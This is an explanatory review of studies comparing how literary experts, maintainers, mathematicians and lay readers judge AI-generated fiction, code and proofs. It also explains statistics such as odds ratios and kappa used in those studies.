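# How experts and non-experts judge AI writing, code and mathematics

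## What can differ when an expert and a non-expert judge the same AI output?

Experts and non-experts often judge the same AI output differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed pairs of short literary passages to 28 readers from university writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers. In each pair, one passage was by a trained writer and the other by a language model working from instructions and examples. When judging writing quality, the readers from writing programs mostly preferred the human passage, while the general readers leaned towards the AI one.

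AI companies use human judgments like these to train and rank their models, so it matters whose judgments they collect. When experts and general readers disagree about AI passages, the general readers may have missed something, or noticed it and not minded. The two groups may also disagree because of a difference unrelated to literary training, such as how much AI prose they have already read.

### Who counts as an expert

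An expert is a judge with training or professional practice in the work's field. A lay judge, usually called a "general reader" in studies of writing, has no such training. A novice, such as a student programmer or a mathematics undergraduate, has begun to learn the field. Novices and lay judges are easy to confuse, and much of the older research on expertise compares experts only with students, who already know a good deal that the public does not. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions, excluded medical students to keep the groups distinct.

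That definition leaves researchers a lot of room. The physicians qualified by their job. Chakrabarty and colleagues went by a degree, the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), which is the standard advanced qualification for creative writers in the United States. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, also used 28 writers, all but one of whom had completed or were working towards an MFA, and cited their publications in literary magazines as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, went by responsibility for a code base. The experts in its study *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) were four active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a shared project. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, recruited mathematicians active in research. These criteria select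 different kinds of people, since a maintainer may have no computer science degree and an MFA holder may never have had to choose what a magazine prints.

Many papers give no criterion for who counts as an expert. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that mention experts or non-experts in their titles. They found no explicit definition in 51, and for 29 they could not work one out even from the study's design. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

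People with credentials may not have better judgement. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler contrast expertise by reputation with expertise by performance. They give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, even eloquent, but does not make the results more accurate. In mathematics and programming, researchers can test experts, at least on whether they catch known errors. Fiction has no answer key, so researchers have to rely more on degrees to identify experts.

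### Detecting and weighing

Two judges of the same work can disagree because one notices an error, a cliché or a missing step that the other misses. They can also notice the same things but weigh them differently. For example, both may see that a story is clear and unoriginal, but one cares more about the clarity. Pointing out what one judge missed should resolve much of the first kind of disagreement, since most people who look at a missing step will agree that it is missing, but pointing may not help at all with the second kind.

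Mathematics has the clearest example of experts detecting errors that non-experts miss. Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they decided whether short arguments were valid proofs. According to the summary in *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), all the mathematicians rejected the arguments that contained clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did so about half the time. The groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable, and Inglis and Alcock note that the mathematicians sometimes disagreed with each other. Even when everyone accepts a proof, experts and non-experts can weigh its qualities differently. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports from earlier research that expert readers look for the big picture and for methods they can use again. A student who only wants to be convinced might well prefer a proof that works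 through every line and offers neither.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that AI models had written, and gave a main reason for each one they would have sent back. Some patches had faults that a reviewer has to detect, such as failing to fix the problem or breaking other code. Others had problems with "code quality", such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. A beginner may notice that a patch is verbose but accept it because it works now, while the maintainer gives the verbosity more weight because they will have to change the code later.

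In writing, clichés are the obvious example of something an expert may detect and a non-expert miss, because a reader has to have met a phrase many times before it sounds worn. Experts and non-experts may also weigh what they notice differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked judges to justify their choices in a few sentences. Lay judges wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow, while judges who were writers discussed narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. The two groups seem to weigh these qualities differently, but they may instead differ in what they notice, since we cannot tell from the written reasons whether a reader who never mentions syntax thought it unimportant or did not notice it.

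### Correctness and perceived quality

Fiction is hard to judge partly because no test independent of the judges can show whether a story is good. A programmer can run tests that compare what a program does with what it should do. A mathematician can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A copy editor can catch a misspelling or a character whose eyes change colour between chapters, but these checks don't measure the story's overall quality.

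Automatic checks also have limits. A test covers only what its author thought to check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from real pull requests can also be too strict, because their authors wrote them to validate one specific change and not every acceptable solution. Formal proof leaves much less room for error, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

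Even a perfect check of correctness would not settle perceived quality, which is how good a judge says a work is. METR looked at AI pull requests that had passed the automatic tests and estimated that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of them. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the fraction could change. Some of these patches had functional faults that the tests missed. Others had no such faults, but the maintainers still did not want the code in the project. Similarly, a proof can be correct without helping the reader understand why the theorem holds. In fiction, perceived quality is almost all there is to judge.

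### Surface features and underlying principles

The classic evidence that experts and beginners see different things in the same material comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students (their experts) and eight undergraduates who had just completed a semester of mechanics to group 24 mechanics problems by similarity of solution. The problems came from a textbook, three from each of eight chapters, and each was typed on a card. Participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not solve the problems in order to sort them. They then sorted the cards a second time, to show whether their groups were stable, and explained the groups.

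The experts sorted the problems into 8.4 groups on average and the novices into 8.6, but the groups contained different problems. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired problems that had no obvious resemblance in wording, objects or equations but could be solved with the same law, conservation of energy in one pair and Newton's second law in another. The experts also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

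To test this reading, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that combined surface features and physical laws in different ways, so that objects such as springs appeared in problems that relied on different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by the objects in them, and put two momentum problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy. A physics professor sorted almost entirely by law. The paper gives detailed groupings for only four people in this experiment, so the results illustrate the reading more than they test it.

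A smaller result from the same paper bears on detecting and weighing. Eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them decide how difficult a problem was. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the novices had circled nearly all the experts' words. The novices had therefore noticed the words, but the experts inferred more from them. For example, one physicist who read that a block "is dropped" from a height was already considering conservation of energy. Experts can detect things the text never states by inferring them.

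These findings are only tentative evidence that non-experts judge AI output by its fluent surface and experts by what lies beneath. Sorting problems is a different task from judging quality, and later studies have cast doubt on the physics result itself. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, ran a similar exercise with about 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. The better-prepared introductory students overlapped widely with the graduate students, and the professors did much better than the graduate students, which makes it doubtful that the PhD students in the 1981 study were experts. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, compared 18 professors with 23 novices and found that most of the variation came from a difference in sorting style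 that was independent of expertise. Based on an informal survey of their colleagues, they add that attempts to repeat the 1981 experiment fail more often than not and that the failures go unpublished. In experiments by Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, misleading surface resemblances clearly hurt the experts' performance too. This evidence supports only a tendency for experts to rely less on surface features than novices do, and the tendency varies with the problems and with who counts as an expert.

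### How studies measure a difference in judgement

In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two works without knowing who or what made them. Chakrabarty and colleagues also randomised which passage appeared on the left. Judges don't have to agree on what seven out of ten means, but their choices don't show how much better they thought one work was, and a judge who dislikes both must still pick one.

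With a rating scale, judges instead give a number, perhaps from 1 to 5, and can rate accuracy and clarity separately. But people use scales differently, and generous judges may give everything a high mark. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* the laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably, with little difference between their scores. Averages can also hide a conflict between groups. Where the physicians scored ChatGPT's answers as more complete and accurate, the laypeople tended to find them harder to understand.

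Researchers often report pairwise results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose lay judges pick the AI passage in 60 of 100 pairs and experts pick it in 20. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for the lay judges and 20/80 = 0.25 for the experts, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The lay judges chose the AI passage only three times as often as the experts, even though the odds ratio is 6.

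Chakrabarty and colleagues instead calculate the ratio within each group of readers, dividing the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so a value above 1 favours AI. For writing quality, they report 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the general readers. Reading these ratios as shares would exaggerate the preferences. If AI wins 60 pairs in 100, its odds are 60/40 and the human's are 40/60, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.25, the square of the plain odds. A ratio of 1.82 therefore corresponds to AI winning a little over 57 pairs in 100. The general readers chose the AI passage between 50 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the model.

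Agreement between judges needs a separate measure, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree on half of all pairs on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. In the invented example below, two judges each pick the better passage from ten pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | AI | Human | AI | AI | Human | AI | Human | AI | Human | AI |
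| Judge B | AI | Human | Human | AI | AI | AI | Human | Human | Human | AI |
| Same choice? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

They agree on seven pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Judge A picks AI six times and Judge B five times. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would pick AI with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and both would pick the human passage with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which makes an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

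κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Correcting for chance can lower the score a lot when both judges pick the same option most of the time. If each judge picked AI in nine of ten pairs and they agreed on eight pairs, the expected agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be slightly below zero.

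In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of writing quality, agreement among trained readers reached a kappa of 0.41, almost the figure in the example, while agreement among general readers was 0.08. The general readers still showed a clear overall preference for the AI passages, which random choices would not have produced. People with varied tastes can agree on very little pair by pair and still have an overall preference as a group.

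## Do literary experts and ordinary readers prefer the same AI writing?

In one experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a language model wrote from instructions and examples. Literary experts chose a human writer's version over the AI version nearly three times in four, while general readers chose the AI version slightly more often than not. After the model had further training on one author's books, both groups preferred the AI version, general readers by the wider margin. Results from other studies with expert judges only partly match these.

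### How the experiment worked

The 28 experts both wrote and judged the human excerpts. For each excerpt, an expert chose a well-known author to imitate and received a prompt containing twenty excerpts from that author's work, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a passage the author had published. The expert then wrote a new version of that passage in the author's voice, in no more than 450 words. Three experts imitated each of the 50 authors, which gave 150 human excerpts. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. Five doctoral students in English literature wrote the style descriptions and helped choose the authors, who included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Ernest Hemingway.

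The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author from the same prompts. This method, called in-context prompting, gives a model instructions and examples without changing the model itself. The researchers paired each of the 150 AI excerpts with a human excerpt for the same author.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. They left the test passage for each author out of the training material. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author, making 90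 pairs. Training on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

Readers answered two questions, one about writing quality and one about stylistic fidelity. For quality, they picked the better of two excerpts, and an on-screen note told them to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's own passage and picked the excerpt closer to it in style and voice. Three experts judged each pair, and no expert judged a pair that contained their own work. Nineteen general readers also judged each pair, or 21 for the fine-tuned excerpts. The general readers were natives of the United States or Britain recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

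### Preferences before and after fine-tuning

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 again means a preference for the AI, and "AI chosen" is the share of judgments in favour of the AI excerpt. The share for the prompted models is an average over all three.

| AI excerpts | Question | Readers | Odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
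| Prompted | Quality | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Fidelity | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Fidelity | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fidelity | Experts | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Fidelity | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

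With prompted models, experts and general readers differed on fidelity as well as quality. Experts clearly thought the human imitation was closer to the author's writing, but general readers showed no preference between the human and AI imitations, even with the author's own passage in front of them.

The averages combine very different results for different models. Experts picked GPT-4o's excerpt for quality 19 percent of the time, while general readers picked it 62 percent of the time. Experts picked Gemini's excerpt as rarely as GPT-4o's, and general readers picked it about half the time. Experts picked Claude's excerpt 43 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of 33 to 54 percent, which includes an even split. GPT-4o was general readers' favourite model but one of the two that experts liked least. The experts' low opinion of prompted AI prose mostly reflected their dislike of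 GPT-4o's and Gemini's excerpts.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so the fairest comparison is with prompted GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, the model's share of quality preferences rose much more among experts (from 19 to 58 percent) than among general readers (from 62 to 70 percent). The comparison is not exact because the prompted excerpts covered all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30.

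This narrowed the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 12 on quality, and from 22 to 6 on fidelity. To see whether the remaining gap could be due to chance, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an interaction test, which checks whether the preference for AI over human text depends on the group of readers. They found that it did for both fidelity (p = 0.021) and, more clearly, quality (p < 0.0001).

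The experts' 58 percent on quality is the least certain of the fine-tuning results. Its confidence interval, 52 to 64 percent, accounts for each expert judging many pairs, but not for chance variation in what the models wrote, and there were only 30 fine-tuned passages. The experts also agreed closely about which pairs the AI had won, with a kappa of 0.67, so three verdicts on one pair gave less information than verdicts on three different pairs would have. With another 30 passages, the experts might well split evenly. Their 74 percent on fidelity is more secure because it is much further from 50 percent.

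That high kappa also means that the experts saw clear differences between the excerpts. They mostly agreed on which was better in each pair, the AI excerpt in some and the human excerpt in others. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that expert agreement rose after fine-tuning. It did rise on quality, but on fidelity it fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

### Why an odds ratio of 8.16 means 74 percent

The AI won 74 percent of the experts' fidelity judgments, not the 89 percent (8.16 / 9.16) that 8.16 would imply if it were ordinary odds. These ratios are the square of the plain odds because the statistical model enters each judgment as two rows, one for each excerpt, marked as chosen or not chosen. It then divides the odds that an AI row is marked "chosen" by the odds that a human row is.

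The AI won 200 of the experts' 270 fidelity judgments of fine-tuned excerpts, so its plain odds were 200/70 = 2.86. To get from the published ratio back to a share, take the square root first:

√8.16 = 2.86, and 2.86 / (2.86 + 1) = 0.74

The same correction applies to the prompted models. The experts preferred the human excerpts by odds of about two and a half to one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as "six- to eight-fold preferences."

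### Two papers on one experiment

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report the same experiment, with the same 28 experts but 131 general readers instead of 516. Some of their percentages look more extreme. For example, they report that experts preferred the quality of human writing to that of prompted AI in 82.7 percent of cases, compared with the 73 percent implied by the table above.

The researchers counted pairs rather than individual judgments, deciding each pair by a majority of three experts or five general readers. Majority voting enlarges a lead. If three experts judged ten pairs and split two to one for the human excerpt every time, the human writers would win 67 percent of the judgments but 100 percent of the pairs. The effect is small when a group is nearly evenly split, as the general readers were. They preferred the prompted AI in 56 percent of pairs, compared with 57 percent of judgments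 in the larger sample.

The two papers also differ on whether a gap between experts and general readers remains after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted pairs and found that experts preferred the AI's writing on quality in 62.2 percent of them and general readers in 68.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 90 pairs per group, a test can easily miss a difference of that size. A difference did appear in the larger sample of general readers, with every judgment counted, and that result is the better guide. However, the two papers are only one piece of evidence on what experts prefer, because the same experts read the same excerpts in both.

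### Noise or variety of taste

General readers agreed with each other very little (kappa of 0.08). Two general readers who saw the same pair made the same choice only about 55 percent of the time, compared with at least 70 percent for two experts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to "inherently diverse tastes" and say they expected it. But many of these readers may have chosen carelessly. Kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations, because two readers will often disagree if one loves long sentences and the other hates them, or if both barely look at the text.

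The general readers may have been careless. They earned about $15 an hour, while the experts earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality and $100 for ten on fidelity. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but this cutoff was lenient, since two excerpts could total 900 words, which few people read in under three minutes. However, every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences quoting the text, and the researchers screened these justifications for generic or AI-written answers.

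The general readers preferred AI clearly enough overall that their choices can't have been pure noise. Their agreement on fidelity also rose from 0.10 to 0.26 after fine-tuning, with the same task and the same kind of recruit. Careless readers would, if anything, have hidden some of the preference for AI. General readers chose the prompted AI 57 percent of the time on quality, so if a third of them had picked at random, the rest must have chosen it about 61 percent of the time.

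Large panels can make up for much of the disagreement between judges. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how consistent an average over several judges will be, gives a reliability of roughly 0.62 for 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08, and roughly 0.68 for three experts with a kappa of 0.41. A second panel of 19 general readers would therefore rank the pairs in a fairly similar order. General readers seem to share a weak common taste, but much of each reader's judgment is individual. Having the same people judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would show whether their individual preferences last, but Chakrabarty and colleagues report no such repeat.

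### Limits of the experiment

A 450-word passage has little room for plot or character development, so readers mostly judged sentences and voice. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon said he was fairly confident that the imitation of style would carry over to longer work, because a voice shows up quickly. He expected models to have more trouble keeping a plot and its characters consistent over a whole book, but neither group of readers has tested this.

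The task was also to imitate a famous author using supplied content, so nobody had to think of a story worth telling, which many people would call the hardest part of writing one. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the authors' original passages because readers might have recognised them. When a fine-tuned model beats "human writing" here, it has therefore beaten a young writer's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, not Ishiguro's own writing. One could object that the experts had been trained to find their own voices but were asked to write in someone else's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that imitation is a normal part of learning to write, and that they let the experts choose whom to imitate.

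The researchers regenerated any fine-tuned excerpt that left out required content or copied the original, and then had GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors, awkward constructions and inconsistencies. They describe no such clean-up for the human excerpts. This difference seems more likely to have affected the verdicts on quality than those on fidelity, but the experiment gives no way to measure the effect.

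Results also varied by author. Fine-tuned models won more than half the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers cast 63 of the 72 votes on each author, so these results mainly reflect their preferences rather than those of experts. The biggest exception on fidelity was Tony Tulathimutte, an American writer of dark comic fiction full of internet slang, for whom the AI won only 18 percent of judgments. In the University of Michigan interview, Dhillon suggested that Tulathimutte had published too little to train on, and that his humour and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy without making them bland. The second explanation is more convincing, because the amount of training text was almost unrelated to how well the AI did across the 30 authors.

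The experts all lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35 years old, and came from a small number of writing programmes. The human excerpts they judged were by people with the same training, so their preference could partly be for the kind of prose those programmes teach. Magazine editors, critics, and novelists who never took a writing degree might judge differently.

The models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to parity with the experts without fine-tuning, so the experts' low ratings of the other two are a poor guide to how they would rate a current model. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a more recent figure for general readers. In a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI. That is close to the 57 percent in the experiment, but the quiz figure does not separate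 experts from other readers.

### Earlier studies with one kind of judge

Several earlier studies used only experts or only non-experts, and their results also differed by type of judge. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests, a long-established psychological measure of creativity, to fiction. Experts used the adapted tests to judge stories from *The New Yorker* and stories that language models had written from the same plots. In *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco and colleagues, 2024), literary critics and scholars compared GPT-4's writing with that of the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) lists both among the studies in which models fell well behind professional writers.

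Non-experts judged AI writing more favorably than experts did. Porter and Machery (2024) stated their main result in their title, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. According to *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), the non-expert readers in that study did worse than chance at telling AI poems from those of well-known poets, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Orwig and colleagues (2024), who also used non-experts, found no significant difference in creativity between short stories by ordinary people and by OpenAI's models.

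Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the experts and non-experts read different texts. The experts read fiction by accomplished professionals, while the non-experts read poems or five-sentence stories, some of them by amateurs. Critics might have liked the AI poems, and non-experts might have preferred Pron.

### Sixty models and sixty people

Ismayilzada and colleagues collected stories from 60 language models and 60 members of the British public who were not trained writers. They gave each person and model three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and asked for a creative story of at most five sentences that avoided the obvious plot, in this case posting a letter. Each person and model wrote for four sets of words, and 431 stories remained after the researchers removed the unusable ones.

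The two groups of judges gave almost opposite ratings. On a five-point scale for creativity, the experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the AI stories 2.33. The non-experts gave the human stories 2.45 and the AI stories 3.65. Three language models used as judges also rated the AI stories higher, by a wider margin than the non-experts did, with averages of 2.41 for the human stories and 4.26 for the AI stories.

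The experts preferred the human stories here even though these had nothing to do with writing programmes. A liking for the prose of their own classrooms, which was a possible explanation for the larger experiment's result, therefore cannot be the whole reason experts favour human writing. The human stories here were a few sentences written quickly for an online study, whereas the AI in the experiment with literary excerpts competed with some of the most promising young writers in America. This difference may explain why the non-experts here leaned so much further towards AI than general readers did in that experiment.

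The experts were only two graduate students in psychology with some experience of creative writing. That is a much weaker qualification than an MFA, though Ismayilzada and colleagues cite research in which such "quasi-experts" rated creativity about as reliably as full experts.

The two groups also read different amounts, which is a more serious problem. The two experts rated all 431 stories. The 96 non-experts rated 273 stories between them, with five ratings per story, or about 14 stories per person. The AI stories were repetitive. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice. Someone who reads 14 stories may never notice the formula, but anyone who reads hundreds will get tired of it, with or without literary training.

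The statistics fit this explanation. The best predictor of the experts' creativity ratings was how much a story differed in meaning from the other stories on the same three words, which a judge can appreciate only after reading the others. For non-experts, it was the number of different words in the story, and the AI stories were longer. Non-experts gave lower ratings to the stories that differed most from the rest. Either literary training or the reading load could have produced this pattern, and the study does not show which did. Having a few non-experts rate all 431 stories would have helped separate the two.

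The judges also guessed whether a person or an AI had written each story. Experts were right 94 percent of the time and non-experts 81 percent. The non-experts therefore recognised most of the AI stories as AI and still found them more creative, so their high ratings did not depend on mistaking the AI for a person.

### Endings for Japanese stories

Asano and Bastos tested only trained readers, and found a much weaker preference for human writing than the American experts had shown. They recruited 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing or Japanese literature, who read the first halves of 25 stories by professional and amateur authors and ranked four endings for each. One was the author's own. ChatGPT-4 wrote another after seeing only the first half, and a third using a detailed prompt. The author and ChatGPT-4 wrote the fourth together, with the author rewriting much of the text.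 The readers did not know which ending was which.

Each ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for fourth. A version that won every time would have scored 250, and random rankings would have given each version an average of 137.5. The collaborative endings averaged 145.0, the authors' own 139.6, ChatGPT-4 with a detailed prompt 134.6, and ChatGPT-4 without one 130.7. Only the difference between the collaborative endings and those by ChatGPT-4 without a detailed prompt was clearly significant. Asano and Bastos conclude that ChatGPT-4 without a detailed prompt is reliably worse than every other version, but their comparisons do not support this, because the difference between its endings and the authors' own was only marginally significant.

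Several factors may explain why these readers were so much less hostile to AI text than the American experts. The criterion for expertise was looser, and 62 percent reported being actively involved in writing or Japanese fiction or having a relevant qualification. ChatGPT-4 was also continuing a story that a person had begun, which gave it a plot and a style to follow. Some of the original writers' endings came from early in longer works and may have seemed to skip important events. The study included no general readers, so it can't show whether a less experienced group would have liked the AI endings even more.

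The authors' own endings received some of the highest scores in the study and some very low ones, while scores for the collaborative endings stayed close together. In group discussions with seven of the participants, people described the collaborative endings as polished and safe but not very original. Asano and Bastos say these endings received the lowest ratings for originality, but the readers never rated originality, so that claim rests on the discussions. The wide spread of scores for the authors' own endings shows that trained readers can disagree sharply about human writing with a strong style. If a study averages their rankings, a version that nobody much dislikes can rank above one that some of them love.

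## What do expert readers respond to, and can their taste be written down?

Expert readers respond to qualities such as voice and imagery, and those who read the same passage often point to the same lines. Researchers have tried to make this taste explicit with lists of questions and models trained on editors' changes. Experts still have to answer the questions, and the best model's judgments matched those of experienced writers about two-thirds of the time.

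### The reasons judges gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote experts and lay judges explaining their choices between imitations of famous authors. In one pair of excerpts, which imitates Tony Tulathimutte, a man comes out as gay in an email to his family, friends and colleagues. An expert preferred one excerpt for its "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice", which has phrases such as "some bullshit Aristotelian lie about fairness". A lay judge preferred the other and explained: "I found the second excerpt hard to grasp at first, had to reread."

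The lay judge called the excerpt "conversational" and found it hard to follow for that reason. The expert noticed the same phrasing, recognised it as Kant's own way of talking used in the narration, and inferred that Kant is funny, hard on himself and addicted to the internet. Similarly, the physicists inferred more than students did from the same words in a problem. If someone had explained whose voice it was, the lay judge might have come to like the excerpt, or might still have preferred one that needs no rereading.

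Experts and lay judges can also like the same passage but give different reasons. One expert and one lay judge both preferred an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, not knowing that a fine-tuned model had written it. The lay judge quoted a sentence about a wild berry and called it a beautiful image. The expert quoted a run of short clauses that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking" and explained how the repetition gave the passage its rhythm.

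The experts' explanations averaged 126 words and the lay judges' 79. The experts may have noticed more, but they had all taught undergraduate writing classes, so they also had more practice at explaining what they noticed. Having to give a reason may have pushed lay judges towards qualities that are easy to name, such as clarity. At least one lay judge, though, clearly noticed the important feature and disliked it. David Foster Wallace is known for very long sentences, and this judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of him were "unbearably long".

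The experts' reasons were sometimes very specific. One pair of excerpts imitated Annie Ernaux, the French Nobel laureate, in a scene where a girl eats out with her father among richer people and sees another girl eating yogurt. Two experts preferred the same excerpt because the other one over-explained. One of them noted that the better excerpt had "I didn't know what yogurt was" as a separate sentence, while the weaker one added "I later learned" after a comma. The expert thought the separate sentence made the knowledge seem to come later, as it had for the girl.

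In another pair, three experts rejected a passage that Gemini wrote in the style of Roxane Gay. One of them listed the ways it repeated a single idea, including "mess of contradictions", "jumble of contradictions" and "kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions". Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose these examples to show experts reasoning alike, but they do not report how often the reasons matched.

### Predicting a reader's choices from the text

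Readers' written reasons depend on how well they can explain themselves. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) instead inferred what readers care about from their scores for stories. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers who ranged from business students to literary critics.

They first measured 17 features of every story, such as average sentence length, how much sentence length varies, how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning, and how positive its tone is. They estimated originality from how hard it was for a small language model to predict the next word.

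The datasets used different scoring systems, so the researchers added up each reader's scores for a story and put the totals on a scale from 0 to 1:

value = (total − reader's lowest total) / (reader's highest total − reader's lowest total)

If a reader's totals ran from 20 to 60, a story with 50 points would get (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. For every pair of stories that a reader had scored differently, the researchers then subtracted one story's features from the other's. If the preferred story averaged 22 words per sentence and the other 15, the difference in sentence length was +7. For each reader, they trained a separate random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to use the 17 differences to predict which story the reader had preferred.

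Finally, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions, which gave every reader a profile of 17 numbers. A clustering method then sorted the profiles into two groups by similarity, without using any information about the readers' expertise. Most of the critics and professional writers were in one group and most of the lay readers were in the other. Creative writing students were split between them.

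The features that best predicted the mostly lay group's choices included sentence length, grammatical complexity, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. For the mostly expert group, they included the variety of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, the range of rhetorical devices and the emotional tone. A feature can help predict readers' choices without showing whether they want more or less of it, so Marco and colleagues also looked at the average features of the texts each group preferred. For example, critics preferred Patricio Pron's film synopses to GPT-4's, possibly because they were tired of constant cheerfulness. On a scale where zero is neutral, the tone of Pron's synopses averaged 0.05 and that of GPT-4's 0.78. Pron's tone also varied much more within a text.

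The finding about vocabulary is unreliable because something went wrong in the calculation. The measure divides the number of words in a text by a count, so it can't be negative, but the averages for the texts that the business students read are −646 for human writers and −239 for the AI. Marco and colleagues still interpret the "less negative" figure as a richer vocabulary.

They also report how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the datasets:

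| Readers | Texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses of about 80 words, from film databases and a small language model | 57.59% |
| 10 creative writing students | Comic stories from a single prompt, 5 by people and 60 by 12 language models | 22.95% |
| 6 literary critics, editors and scholars | Film synopses of about 600 words, by Pron and GPT-4 | 13.12% |
| Creative writing professors, literary agents and trained writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.16% |

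Support for AI falls as expertise rises, but the groups also read different texts. The business students compared a small model's synopses with summaries from sites such as Wikipedia, and some of them saw correct or incorrect author labels. The experts in the last row compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*, one of the most selective magazines in the world, which the business students might well have preferred too.

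The creative writing students' 22.95 percent is an average over 12 models, some of them very weak. The students scored GPT-4 above the human writers on most of the ten criteria, though not on humour or originality. In the fifth dataset, which has no rate in the comparison, lay readers recruited online scored human stories above those of ten older AI systems on every criterion, so whether lay readers prefer AI writing depends on its quality.

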